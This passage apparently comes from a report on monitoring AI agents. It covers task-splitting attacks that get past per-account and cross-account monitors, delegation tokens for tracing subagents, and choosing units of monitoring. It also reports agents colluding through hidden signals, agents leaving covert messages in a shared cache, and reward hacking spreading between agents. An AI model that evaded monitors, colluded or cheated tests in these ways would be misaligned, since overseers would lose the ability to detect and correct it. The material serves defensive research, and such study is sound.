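They also generated a larger set of 11,393 harmless requests, in which some pieces were much more popular than others. For this set, D was 1,998, so stopping every attack meant refusing 17.54% of the harmless requests. If the service refused only 1% of them, about 114 requests, then by the formula at least 94% of attacks would still succeed. Protecting only the quarter of the tasks that need the fewest refusals would mean refusing 2.23% of the harmless requests.

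These percentages refer to honest requests that match part of a harmful task. If such requests made up 1% of a service's traffic, refusing a quarter of them would affect 0.25% of all traffic. The refusals would repeatedly fall on the same kinds of customers, such as programmers who do legitimate security work, even though the service might find the overall rate acceptable.

### Honest users that the service can recognise

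The formula assumes that the attacker's accounts look like everyone else's. This is often too pessimistic, because many honest users return to the same account. A hospital's personnel office may request the table of medical leave every Monday from the same account, while an attacker who avoids reusing accounts has to make the request from a new one.

In that case the service can allow such requests from accounts it recognises and refuse the first one from any account it has not seen before. An honest office loses one request and can then work normally for years, so it loses only a very small share of its requests. The refused request is like the dues for newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's model.

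Sun and colleagues calculated the effect on the same 11,393 harmless requests. When each honest user came from a new account, stopping every attack required refusing 17.54% of the requests. When the honest requests for each piece came from one stable group, it required refusing about 0.80%, or 91 requests, one for each task. The requests were the same in both calculations, so the entire improvement came from recognising who was asking.

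Real customers would fall somewhere between these extremes. The researchers tried 800 random ways of dividing the harmless requests among up to 256 groups, with refusals limited to 1%. The attack success rate was 80% in the median case and below 36% in the 5% of cases most favourable to the defender.

Most of the benefit disappears if the attacker can retry. Even with stable honest groups, 37% of attacks succeed when the attacker gets two attempts at each piece, and 92% succeed with sixteen.

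### Testing monitors against matching requests

Sun and colleagues also tested practical monitors, including adapted versions of TwinGate and of the cross-account monitor from Brown and colleagues. They capped each monitor's refusals at 1% of the harmless requests that matched a piece of an attack and 0.5% of unrelated requests.

At settings that respected both limits, the adapted versions of TwinGate and the cross-account monitor refused no matching requests, so every attack succeeded. The best practical monitor within the limits kept a running summary of related requests, but 97.64% of attacks still got past it. The adapted cross-account monitor ranked requests that could contribute to a harmful task above unrelated requests about 97% of the time. But once the researchers corrected for a flaw in the test material, it could not tell the attackers' requests from matching harmless ones.

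The researchers then imagined a monitor that always correctly identifies which piece of which task each request supplies. Its results depended entirely on which accounts it combined.

| What the monitor adds together | Attacks that succeed | Matching harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Each account separately, when the attacker uses new accounts | 100% | 0% |
| All accounts | 0% | 22.34% |
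| Accounts whose owner really combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

A monitor that adds up the requests from all accounts stops every attack, but only because it also combines requests from unrelated users. To be both safe and fair, it would need information about who combines the answers, which the service's records don't contain.

The practical results deserve less confidence than the proof. Language models wrote the harmless requests, which all began with the same 162 characters. Four of the monitors read only the first 400 characters of each request, so they often stopped before the part that mattered. Sun and colleagues removed the shared opening when testing whether the scores could separate attacks from harmless requests. The limits in the formula do not depend on how well any monitor reads.

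The choice of tasks also favoured the attacker. The researchers screened 491 tasks and found that only 262 could be completed by splitting them up, because the pieces of the others did not work or did not fit together. They then kept the 91 tasks for which every piece had at least ten harmless equivalents. A harmful task that needs an unusual piece would be easier to stop.

### Why both results can be right

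Brown and colleagues found that reading across accounts catches more campaigns, while Sun and colleagues found that an adapted version of the same monitor caught none. Much of the difference comes from the harmless traffic. In Brown's test, this was ordinary coding and web work, so a group of requests all related to breaking into something stood out. In Sun's test, honest users asked for exactly what the attacker needed.

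The formula helps place real campaigns between these two tests. If 50 accounts ask about the servers of one small company, hardly anyone else will be asking the same questions, so D is small. A monitor can then refuse the requests or ask a person to investigate, with little effect on honest users. If the 50 accounts ask for common programming functions that thousands of people need, D is large, and the subject of the requests is almost useless for detecting the campaign.

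The other difference is that real operators often leave links between their accounts, such as the shared payment methods and coordinated timing in the distillation campaigns, or the reused jailbreaks in the two-month test. The proof lets a monitor use every link in the service's records, but it assumes that the attacker has enough unlinked accounts. An operator who makes one mistake with a payment card may no longer fit that assumption. The proof therefore applies to the most careful attackers, and it gives little indication of how many real attackers are that careful.

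Sun and colleagues suggest several ways for a service to overcome the limit. It can link accounts more reliably, make new accounts costly, or obtain trustworthy evidence of who receives the answers and what they do with them. It can also restrict an agent's permissions, so that even a complete set of answers is less dangerous. Evidence about who receives the answers is hard to get from a stranger's computer, but much easier to get when the orchestrator runs on the provider's own systems, because the provider can then record which subagents' results the orchestrator combined.

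## Recording which principal each subagent acts for

An organisation that runs an orchestrator, its subagents and the database they use can give each subagent a credential that names the principal it acts for. Any service that accepts the credential can then add up that principal's activity across subagents, so nobody should have to infer which subagents belong together.

### One request, twenty subagents

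Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks an AI agent to find patients whose prescriptions need reviewing. The agent acts as an orchestrator and divides the work among 20 subagents, which read patient records from a database. The hospital wants each staff member to read at most 100 records a day, including any that their agents read.

If each subagent has its own key and the database applies the limit to each key, the 20 subagents can read 2,000 records, and nothing in the log connects the subagents to each other. If they all use one key, the limit applies to them together, but other people's agents may use that key too. If three pharmacists share a key, one job can use up the allowance for all three, and the log will not show whose job it was. Raising the limit to 300 would let one pharmacist's agents read all 300 records.

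The hospital can avoid both problems with *tokens*, short digital documents that its login server signs so that other services can detect changes. OAuth, a widely used standard, lets software act for a user by presenting a token instead of the user's password. After the pharmacist signs in, the orchestrator holds a token whose *subject* is the pharmacist.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) describes how each subagent can then get its own token. Subagent 7 sends the server a subject token, which identifies the principal it is to act for, and an actor token, which identifies the subagent itself. The server checks both and, if it allows the delegation, issues a new token for the database. The new token can permit less than the original and expire sooner. In one of the standard's examples, it lasts one minute.

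The new token still has the pharmacist as its subject, and its "act" field names the current actor, subagent 7. The orchestrator acted earlier, so its "act" field is nested inside subagent 7's. If subagent 7 started a helper, the helper would be named in the outermost "act" field and the other two would each move one level in. The nested fields form a delegation chain that is sent with the request.

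The chain does not show which of the pharmacist's jobs a request belongs to. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a transaction identifier, "txn", for this purpose. A token service inside the hospital would create the identifier when the request first arrived, and every program that received the token would have to pass the token on unchanged. A program could ask for a replacement token with added information, but the replacement would have to keep the same subject and identifier, and could not permit more than the old one.

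Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, extends this to chains of agents by issuing a replacement token whenever a new agent takes over. Combining the fields from token exchange and transaction tokens, the database might receive the following:

| Field | What it records | From subagent 7 | From subagent 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sub | The principal | Pharmacist 316 | Pharmacist 316 |
| txn | The job | 4821 | 4821 |
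| act | The current actor, with earlier ones inside | Subagent 7 (orchestrator) | Subagent 8 (orchestrator) |
| scope | What the token permits | Read prescriptions | Read prescriptions |
| exp | When the token expires | 10:05 | 10:05 |

Raut's draft instead keeps the first agent's name in the "act" field throughout and puts the current agent's name in a separate field. A monitor that expected the arrangement in the table would attribute all 20 subagents' reads to the orchestrator. The draft also adds a count of how many agents the request has passed through. This count would be two for every subagent, whether there were 20 or 2,000, so a monitor would use the shared "txn" to connect them.

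### One budget for all of them

The database can now keep one total of records read for each subject. When a subagent asks for a record, the database counts the request toward the pharmacist's total and refuses it if the total would exceed 100. Twenty subagents could read five records each, and starting 20 more would not raise the limit. Tulshibagwale and colleagues leave each service to decide what a valid token permits, so the hospital would have to write the budget rule itself.

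The database has to update the total before it releases anything. Suppose the total is 95 when all 20 subagents ask for five records at once. If the database compares each request only with the old total, it will approve all 20, and the total will reach 195.

The transaction identifier is a poor basis for a daily limit because the pharmacist would get a new budget with every job. A long job might get several budgets, since transaction tokens last minutes at most and the token service may not replace one that has already expired. The identifier is more useful for limiting or investigating a single job.

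A shared identifier can also cause trouble if the hospital uses it to catch stolen tokens. A thief would have to reuse an identifier, so Tulshibagwale and colleagues suggest that a service could refuse any identifier it has received before. If 20 subagents shared one, the database would answer the first and refuse the other 19.

Under token exchange, the database may base access decisions on the token's main fields and the current actor, but earlier actors in the delegation chain are for information only. The hospital can therefore enforce the pharmacist's budget, but it could not use the earlier actors' names to block every subagent of a particular orchestrator. A monitor could still use those names to raise an alert.

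The standard also allows *impersonation*, in which the new token names only the pharmacist. Her budget would still work, but no one could tell from the log which subagent had read a record, or whether she had read it herself.

A shared identifier could also help stop the orchestrator from joining the two staff tables that together reveal who has been ill. If two subagents each request one table under the same "txn", the database can refuse the second request.

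The hospital would still have to decide in advance which combinations are sensitive. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asks how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user has permission to see the result. The paper was a request for comments written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and it does not offer an answer.

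### What the proposals for agents link together

The database needs a reliable label for each subagent. Behaviour cannot serve as the label because the same prompt can lead an agent to act differently each time (*AI Identity*, 2026). Most standards work treats an agent as a *workload*, meaning a running program, and gives it a cryptographic identity. SPIFFE is a common framework for this.

Ramil and colleagues point out that SPIFFE identifies the machine or container where a program runs, not the model, and does not link it to a responsible person. According to *AI Identity*, a proposal called AIMS would add that link with credentials that tie each agent to its owner.

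Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose an ID for each *instance* of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session. The ID could link to information such as past incidents, safety certificates and the name of the company running the system. It could also list the instances that created this one and those it created. Suppose a user tells one instance to run an influence campaign, and it creates many others, each targeting a different person. An investigator who found one of them could use the IDs to trace the original instance and then the rest.

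Those links connect agents to one another but do not have to identify a person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *identity binding* for checking who a person or company is and then linking them to an agent or its actions. The paper compares this to a number plate, which a registry links to a driver. An agent may be linked to several parties, such as the employee who uses it, the manager who reviews its work and their employer, so a service would have to choose whose budget to charge.

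Lin and colleagues propose a stricter check, in which the agent compares the operator's biometric data with a stored template before it will work. This would stop a colleague from borrowing the agent, but the hospital's subagents would still need tokens to show what the pharmacist had asked them to do.

### Standards, drafts and working systems

OAuth and SPIFFE are available now. The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, uses OAuth as its main method of granting access. A company can also record links between agents in its own logs without waiting for a shared standard, as Anthropic does with the run numbers that connect the agents in a scripted workflow.

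The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has published token exchange as a Proposed Standard. Much of the work on chains of agents is still in drafts, which expire after six months unless renewed. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that token exchange has no common rules for preserving or checking a chain across successive exchanges. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent who acts for whom in several kinds of token.

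| Proposal | What it links | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange (Jones and colleagues) | A request to its principal and the agents acting for them | Proposed Standard |
| Transaction tokens (Tulshibagwale and colleagues) | All calls in a job to one principal and one identifier | IETF working-group draft |
| Transaction tokens for agents (Raut) | A job to its first and current agents | One author's draft, with an expiry date of 23 November |
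| Verifiable actor chains (Prasad and colleagues) | Each step of a delegation chain to the next | Draft, expires 17 December |
| Actor profile (McGuinness) | Actors to principals, across token types | One author's draft, with an expiry date of 1 November |
| IDs for AI systems (Chan and colleagues, 2024) | An instance to information about it and to related instances | Research proposal |
| Binding Agent ID (Lin and colleagues) | A verified person to an agent's program | Prototype |

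NIST plans to show companies how to apply such standards to agents, but has not yet published its guide. Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) reports that the February paper by Booth and colleagues drew more than 600 formal responses. In mid-November, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project as soliciting comments. The first phase will cover agents inside companies but not those from untrusted sources, which a monitor would find hardest to link.

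### Where the record breaks

A delegation chain is only as reliable as the program that starts it. The transaction token draft lets a program use an unsigned document to name the person it is acting for. The token service must check that the program has permission to request tokens, but someone who took over an approved program might be able to attribute their own activity to any member of staff.

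Many requests would never enter the chain. An old access key may have no recorded owner, and NIST's *Back to the Future* points out that such a key does not prove who is using it. People also give agents their own passwords, so a service can't always tell the agent from the person. The pharmacist's budget would cover all her agents' reads only if the database rejected credentials that do not name a principal.

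Agents may also find credentials that nobody gave them. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents had Hugging Face credentials among their stored files. If an agent uses a stolen credential, the log may link its activity to the credential's owner instead of the agent's principal. A wrong link is worse than a missing one, because a monitor that relies on the log could add the activity to an innocent person's total.

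Calls between organisations are harder to record because a transaction token is valid only within one *trust domain*, a group of systems under the same security rules. If the hospital's agent asks an outside laboratory for test results, the laboratory has to decide whether to believe the hospital about who is asking. Tulshibagwale and colleagues refer to a separate specification for carrying identity across domains. Prasad and colleagues propose six arrangements, some of which disclose only part of the chain. Partial disclosure protects the hospital's internal details but leaves the laboratory with less information for an investigation.

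A common token format would not be enough to establish trust. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST that many of the risks come from how organisations decide whom to trust. Its examples included improvised lists of approved parties, keys that staff register by hand, and weak ways of cancelling access.

Cancelling access is awkward even inside the hospital because, under token exchange, cancelling the pharmacist's original token does not automatically cancel the 20 tokens her subagents obtained with it. This may not matter much if those tokens last a minute, but if they last a day, the subagents could keep reading until the following morning.

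Resellers create another gap, because if an AI company counted all requests against the reseller, unrelated customers would share one budget, as with the pharmacists' shared key. The reseller could label each customer's requests, but a dishonest reseller, such as the operator of a proxy network like those in the distillation case, could make up the labels. The 2024 proposal by Chan and colleagues leaves chains of resellers to later work.

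Even a complete and accurate record does not link agents that have different principals, such as the pricing agents of competing shops. Reid and colleagues conclude that some of the failures that arise between organisations' agents are beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls.

### Privacy and access for small developers

An ID that connects everything a person's agents do would also make that person easier to watch. If every service used the same ID for the pharmacist's agents, the services could combine their records of her purchases, medical questions and political interests. Chan and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that an organisation that obtains a user's identity can pass it on, deliberately or accidentally.

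Leaving out the name does not fully solve this. In the system Lin and colleagues propose, people can prove that they are verified without publishing their identity. But each agent's public record contains the address of its owner's record, so anyone could list all the agents with the same owner. That would help a monitor, but anyone who identified the owner of one agent would also know who owned the rest of the agents on that list.

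To apply a budget, the hospital's database only needs a label that stays the same for all the pharmacist's activity there, not a name or a public list. The subject of a transaction token can be a meaningless string, as long as it is unique within the trust domain. The token service can keep the list that matches strings to staff, and the hospital can limit name lookups to investigations.

Chan and colleagues (2025) suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold this information for agents on the wider internet. It could release a person's identity only to authorised parties, or confirm that a real person is responsible without identifying them. Users would have to trust the intermediary to protect its list and resist improper demands for it. The intermediary could also give each service a different pseudonym, but that would again hide a campaign spread over several services.

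A service could also protect privacy by asking for a user's identity only when an agent does something risky. Chan and colleagues (2024) suggest that including a user identifier may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings, such as work on critical infrastructure. Most users would then not have to identify themselves, but this approach works poorly when activity is split up, because each piece can look low-risk. If every request carried a pseudonym, a service could link the pieces and ask for a name only if they looked worrying together.

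Compulsory IDs could also shut out small developers. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer has no large AI company to issue an ID for it. In the 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues recommend that services still admit agents without IDs, although a payment service might limit how fast those agents can act. They also suggest an ID could let an agent skip a CAPTCHA.

Neither measure would seriously hinder an agent without an ID on one website. But if most large services adopted them, agents without IDs would be slower almost everywhere, and an ID would become necessary in practice. HTTPS, the secure version of the web's basic protocol, became normal in a similar way. No central authority enforced it, but browsers and search engines encouraged websites to adopt it.

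Small websites could keep up partly because they can get the necessary certificates for free. Free agent IDs would help small developers in the same way, but if the issuer did not check who was asking, one person could collect thousands of them.

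## Choosing the unit of monitoring for AI agents

The hospital can count by principal because it issues the tokens and owns the database. Most operators control only part of the system, so their choice of unit depends on what they can see as well as what they want to catch.

Suppose a retailer lets a marketing firm look up customers in a database of 100,000 records. The firm has five accounts with an AI company, and each account runs ten subagents. Over ten days, the 50 subagents copy the whole database. Each one opens ten sessions a day and reads 20 records per session, and no two subagents read the same record.

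The retailer's contract allows the firm 3,000 records a day. All users of the database together normally read about 5,000 a day, with a standard deviation of 500.

| Unit | Records per day in the example | Splitting it withstands | What it misses | Data it needs | Whom it can wrongly burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session | 20 | Many steps within one session | Work that continues in another session | One transcript | One user, during one task |
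| Credential or subagent | 200 | Many sessions under one label | Work divided among subagents | Logs with a separate label for each | Colleagues who share a key |
| Account | 2,000 | Many subagents in one account | Work in other accounts | The AI company's account records | Everyone who uses the account |
| Principal | 10,000 | Many accounts of one principal | Several principals acting together, or accounts in false names | Verified owners or delegation records | Uninvolved staff of the same firm |
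| Inferred campaign | Up to 10,000, depending on the links | Many accounts that leave common traces | Accounts without common traces | Content, timing and payment details from many customers | Strangers who resemble the campaign |
| Protected resource | 15,000, including ordinary use | Any number of identities that use the same resource | Harm without a common target | The resource's access log | Other users of the resource |
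| Whole population | Everything that all agents read | Any splitting among the agents it covers | Campaigns that are small compared with the total | Activity records from everyone | Everyone, if the response slows the whole system |

The limit of 3,000 would raise no alarm if the retailer applied it to each session, subagent or account, but the firm's total of 10,000 is more than three times that. The database's total of 15,000 is 20 standard deviations above normal. The population is far too large a unit here. If the AI company's agents read ten million records a day from all kinds of databases, with a standard deviation of 200,000, the copying would add only 0.05 standard deviations to the total.

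None of these counts proves that the firm did anything wrong. The retailer might have hired it to move the records to new software, and an authorised transfer would produce the same numbers.

### Counting at the database

The retailer can count reads of its database without knowing who is reading. If the firm used 5,000 subagents under 500 accounts, or shared the work with nine other firms, the total would still be 15,000 reads a day.

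This works because a full copy is large compared with the database's ordinary traffic, unlike the 1,000 extra reads in the archive example.

A slower copy is harder to detect. Spread over 100 days, it adds 1,000 reads a day, or two standard deviations. The retailer could still detect it from the monthly total, which would be about 11 standard deviations above normal. Spread over 1,000 days, the copy would take 225 days to reach three standard deviations, by which time the firm would have 22,500 records. These figures assume that ordinary traffic is steady and independent from day to day, which would not hold during a Christmas sale.

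Counting how many *different* records people read would help. Ordinary users mostly look up customers with recent orders, so they might read only 20,000 different records in a month. The 100-day copy would raise that to about 44,000, and the ten-day copy to all 100,000.

Password systems already count failed logins by the account being targeted, regardless of where the attempts come from. NIST's digital identity guidelines allow at most 100 consecutive failed attempts with one password or other login method on a single user's account. The system must then disable that login method. A hundred guesses at a six-digit code have a one in 10,000 chance of success. But the limit also lets anyone lock the owner out by deliberately making 100 wrong guesses. NIST suggests ways to reduce this risk, such as ignoring earlier failures once the owner logs in successfully.

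Monitoring too small a target brings back the original problem, because an attack can be spread across many targets. In the attack that Haugsness described, the guesses ran through different usernames, so a limit for each username would have worked no better than a limit for each address. Even the whole server never received more than 20 guesses in an hour. A single server was also too small a unit at the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory. Javed and Paxson found that about half of the large attacks there were part of wider ones. On average, roughly 70% of the attacking addresses also appeared at other sites in the same period, so the laboratory had only part of the evidence.

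Agents can also communicate through a shared resource. OpenAI's agents could install software packages from a shared repository, and they left messages by creating directories in its cache. Wijk and colleagues report that within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand, or about 20 each. A monitor on the repository could have counted the new directories without knowing which agents were working together. Whether the total would have looked unusual depends on how many directories ordinary installations create.

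### Comparing every query with every other

Several years ago, researchers who protect image classifiers had to choose between counting by account and counting by resource. An attacker can fool a classifier by making tiny changes to a picture until it is mislabelled, which usually takes thousands of nearly identical queries. An early defence looked for similar queries within each account's history. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) points out that anyone with several accounts could easily defeat it, and that a memory shared across accounts detects similar queries no matter how many accounts send them.

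*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) proposed such a shared memory. The system rounds the colour values in an image, takes overlapping runs of, for example, 20 values, and turns each run into a number with a hash that is impractical to reverse. A small image produces about 3,000 of these numbers, and the system stores the 50 largest as a fingerprint, which is nearly the same for nearly identical images. If a new image's fingerprint shares more than a set number of these numbers with any stored fingerprint, the system rejects the image, whoever sent it.

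Li and colleagues tested five kinds of attack. The system usually detected four of them within two to six queries, and the fifth within 40 on average. It caught more than 90% of the individual queries in those four attacks, while the earlier defence caught less than 2%. Li and colleagues chose to reject suspicious queries instead of banning accounts, so an innocent user would lose only one answer to a false alarm.

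*Blacklight* is now mainly of historical interest. According to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), some later attacks can evade it, and a series of harmless but similar images, such as stills from a security camera, may trigger it.

The retailer's count works because copying a database requires reading its records, and *Blacklight* works because the attacks it detects require sending similar pictures to a classifier. Many harmful activities have no such requirement. If 50 subagents each send a fraudulent message to a different person, each inbox receives one message, and there is no shared target where the messages can be counted. The distillation campaigns did have a shared target, Anthropic's model, but it serves so many other customers that a simple count of requests would probably have shown little.

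Counting reads also fails when the harm comes from combining a few answers, as with the two staff tables. *DProvDB* (2023) describes a database that adds random noise to its answers so that they reveal little about any individual. Each answer uses up part of a privacy budget, which the database tracks for each analyst and for each *view*, a defined selection of the data. It also coordinates the noise in different analysts' answers to limit what they could learn by pooling them, so it doesn't have to work out which analysts are colluding. Noisy answers suit questions about averages and totals, but the marketing firm needs to look up individual customers, and noisy addresses would be useless to it.

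### Principals and groups of users

A resource count can show that someone is copying the database, but the retailer also needs to know whom to hold responsible. This need is the best argument for using the principal as the unit. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes that every agent in a market should have a cryptographic identifier tied to its owner's verified legal identity. The link would extend to any agents that an agent helps to create, giving "an unbroken chain of accountability". The paper compares this to corporate law, which can hold a company liable without first dividing the blame among its employees.

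If the retailer monitored by principal, it could suspend the firm's access without finding out which subagent read which record. But it would need delegation records it could trust, and ten firms that each read 1,000 records a day would all stay within their limits.

Groups of users are a better unit to monitor when nobody knows who the principal is. Brown and colleagues argue for monitors that "reason over groups of users rather than isolated transcripts". Their experiment shows why groups matter to a model provider. A freely available model solved none of a set of hard security tasks by itself, but solved 37% to 40% of them when it directed subagents running a stronger model. The stronger model's provider supplied much of the ability but received only fragments of each task.

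In the retailer's case, the AI company could notice 50 subagents querying the same database, even if the five accounts were under five false names. It would also find other firms' agents using that database for ordinary work. Grouping by content would therefore narrow the search, but it would not identify who was combining the answers, and a provider cannot always determine that from its records.

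### The population as the unit

Tomašev and colleagues also argue for a much larger unit. They think *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of specialised agents, none of which has general abilities. Research on AI safety has mostly assumed that AGI will arrive as a single system. In their example, one agent finds the documents for a financial report, another extracts the figures and a third analyses them. Testing each agent separately would miss what the agents can do together, so Tomašev and colleagues want a framework that "moves beyond evaluating and aligning individual agents".

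Such a monitor would track how often agents trade with one another, how quickly they create new agents, and whether a few of them are gathering most of the computing power. It would also look for groups that trade in circles or settle into a permanent core. If an indicator passed its threshold, a "circuit breaker" could make transactions in one part of the market more expensive or, in an emergency, pause all non-essential activity. Tomašev and colleagues would keep the thresholds hidden and change them, because agents may learn to stay just below a fixed one.

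This approach suits the competing shops' pricing agents, where there is no guilty principal to find, but it is much less suitable for finding one copied database. It is also largely a proposal, and Tomašev and colleagues say many of the measures still need development. They warn that a central body able to pause the market would be dangerous if powerful people or the agents gained control of it.

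Work on collusion uses a smaller unit, a group of agents whose members the monitor does not know in advance. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) describe detecting such a group as "a joint inference task over multiple agents". Among n agents, there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 groups of two or more, which is 1,013 groups for ten agents and more than a million billion for 50. A monitor can judge by the group that best fits the evidence, or average the evidence over all the groups. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best for every group size and strength of evidence, and no method was consistently best in their experiments.

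One monitor scores each agent with a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside a language model as it works, and then combines the scores for the group. In one test, agents playing blackjack secretly helped one another count cards through signals in their public messages. On each of four models, the best method had an AUC of 0.99 or 1.00. Claude Sonnet, reading only the transcripts, caught 11 of 20 colluding runs even when given examples.

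Those agents had instructions to collude. When Rose and colleagues tested the probes on agents that had begun colluding without instructions, the probes worked only partly. Reading transcripts is unlikely to catch what the probes miss, because in one such setting the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 episodes. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which the retailer doesn't have and the marketing firm would have only if it ran the model itself.

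### Behaviour that spreads from agent to agent

Agents can influence one another without dividing a task or agreeing on anything. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code just to pass the test.

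Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running the same model. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and could read the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

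That comparison could partly reflect other differences, such as some problems being easier to cheat on. But Vaid also directly varied what agents saw. Adding one cheat, marked as accepted, to the record of teammates' work raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for a newer OpenAI model.

In Vaid's networks, agents with a cheating neighbour were 22 times as likely to cheat as agents without one, and a monitor that treats agents as independent would miss this evidence. An investigator who finds one instance of cheating should next check the agents that could read it. The natural unit of monitoring is the set of agents that share a record, which an operator can look up. Looking for a common objective would be less useful, because each agent was cheating on its own task.

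Detecting a cheat also did not stop it from spreading. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labelled "rejected". This suggests that operators should remove cheats from the shared record as well as label them. When the honest agents in the networks warned others about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

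These results may not apply to other kinds of work. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

### The case for narrow units

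A monitor that reads one session can delete the conversation when the session ends. One that looks for campaigns has to keep conversations from many innocent people, because no one can tell in advance which conversations are related. Counting reads at the database is less intrusive than either, since the retailer needs only the record numbers and the times of the reads.

Monitoring narrow units also takes fewer resources, and it still catches anything that is plainly harmful in a single transcript. It can do so on the first request, whereas a wider monitor may have to wait for evidence to build up.

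Monitoring wider units creates more ways to make false accusations. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) tests monitors on groups that appear to collude but do not. Some agents coordinate honestly in a private channel, and some receive instructions to collude but refuse. Others openly state a preference or face open pressure to choose the cheapest option. A monitor tested only on ordinary honest groups might appear to detect collusion when it was only detecting private messages. The monitor also has to identify the colluding agents, and it could correctly detect that a group is colluding but misidentify its members.

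The marketing firm's five accounts might belong to five teams, with one employee running the copying job through all of them. If the AI company closed the accounts, it would stop everyone else's work along with the copying. A session or subagent record would better show who started the job. If the unit is the whole population, it may not even be clear who is responsible for an alarm, which Tomašev and colleagues call the "problem of many hands".

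Automatic responses should be milder when the unit of monitoring is wider. When its total is unusual, the retailer could reasonably slow down all large queries for an hour, which would be little more than a nuisance for innocent users. Ending a contract or banning a customer requires evidence about that customer.

### Who can see what

The AI company, the marketing firm and the retailer each hold different records of the same copying.

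| Unit | AI company (provides the model) | Marketing firm (deploys the agents) | Retailer (owns the database) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | Yes, including the conversation | Yes, if it keeps logs | Only the database queries |
| Credential or subagent | Subagents that it runs or that the firm labels | Yes | Credentials that reach the database |
| Account | Yes | Its own five accounts | No |
| Principal | If it knows that one firm owns all five accounts | Yes | If the credentials name the firm |
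| Inferred campaign | Among its own customers | Among its own agents | Among requests to its database |
| Protected resource | Only reads by agents using its models | Only its own reads | Yes |
| Whole population | Only agents using its models | Only its own agents | Only agents that use its database |

If the firm divided the work among agents from three AI companies, each company would have about a third of the evidence, but the retailer's total would be the same. If the 50 subagents instead copied small parts of 50 different retailers' databases, each retailer would find only 200 extra reads a day. The AI company would then be much better placed to notice the pattern.

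Reid and colleagues similarly say that "the controls available, and who can action them" depend on how much governance the agents' operators share. A company that runs all the agents can stop any of them. On a shared platform, a company can stop only its own agents and has to rely on the platform's rules for the rest. On the open internet, nobody has records of all the agents.

An operator can use several units at once, but it has to decide how to combine their alarms. Suppose five monitors each use a different unit and have a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day. If their errors are independent, at least one will go off falsely on about 5% of days. Requiring two particular monitors to go off together reduces this to one day in 10,000, but if each catches 80% of campaigns, the pair catches only 64%. Their errors are unlikely to be fully independent, though, since a Christmas sale would raise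 the counts for both the firm and the database.

Using the units in sequence avoids some of this. The retailer can start with the database total, which is hard to evade, and break it down by principal only when the total is unusual. It would then find that one firm accounted for about 10,000 of the day's 15,000 reads. The firm could check its own logs to find the orchestrator and the person who started it, or explain that the transfer was authorised. Banks likewise combine a fixed reporting threshold with a duty to look more closely at suspicious customers.

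The sequence fails if the firm refuses to help or the credentials don't identify the firm. In that case, the retailer could send the AI company the times and wording of the suspicious queries, without any customer records, and the AI company could search its logs for matches. OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their records in a similar way in July.
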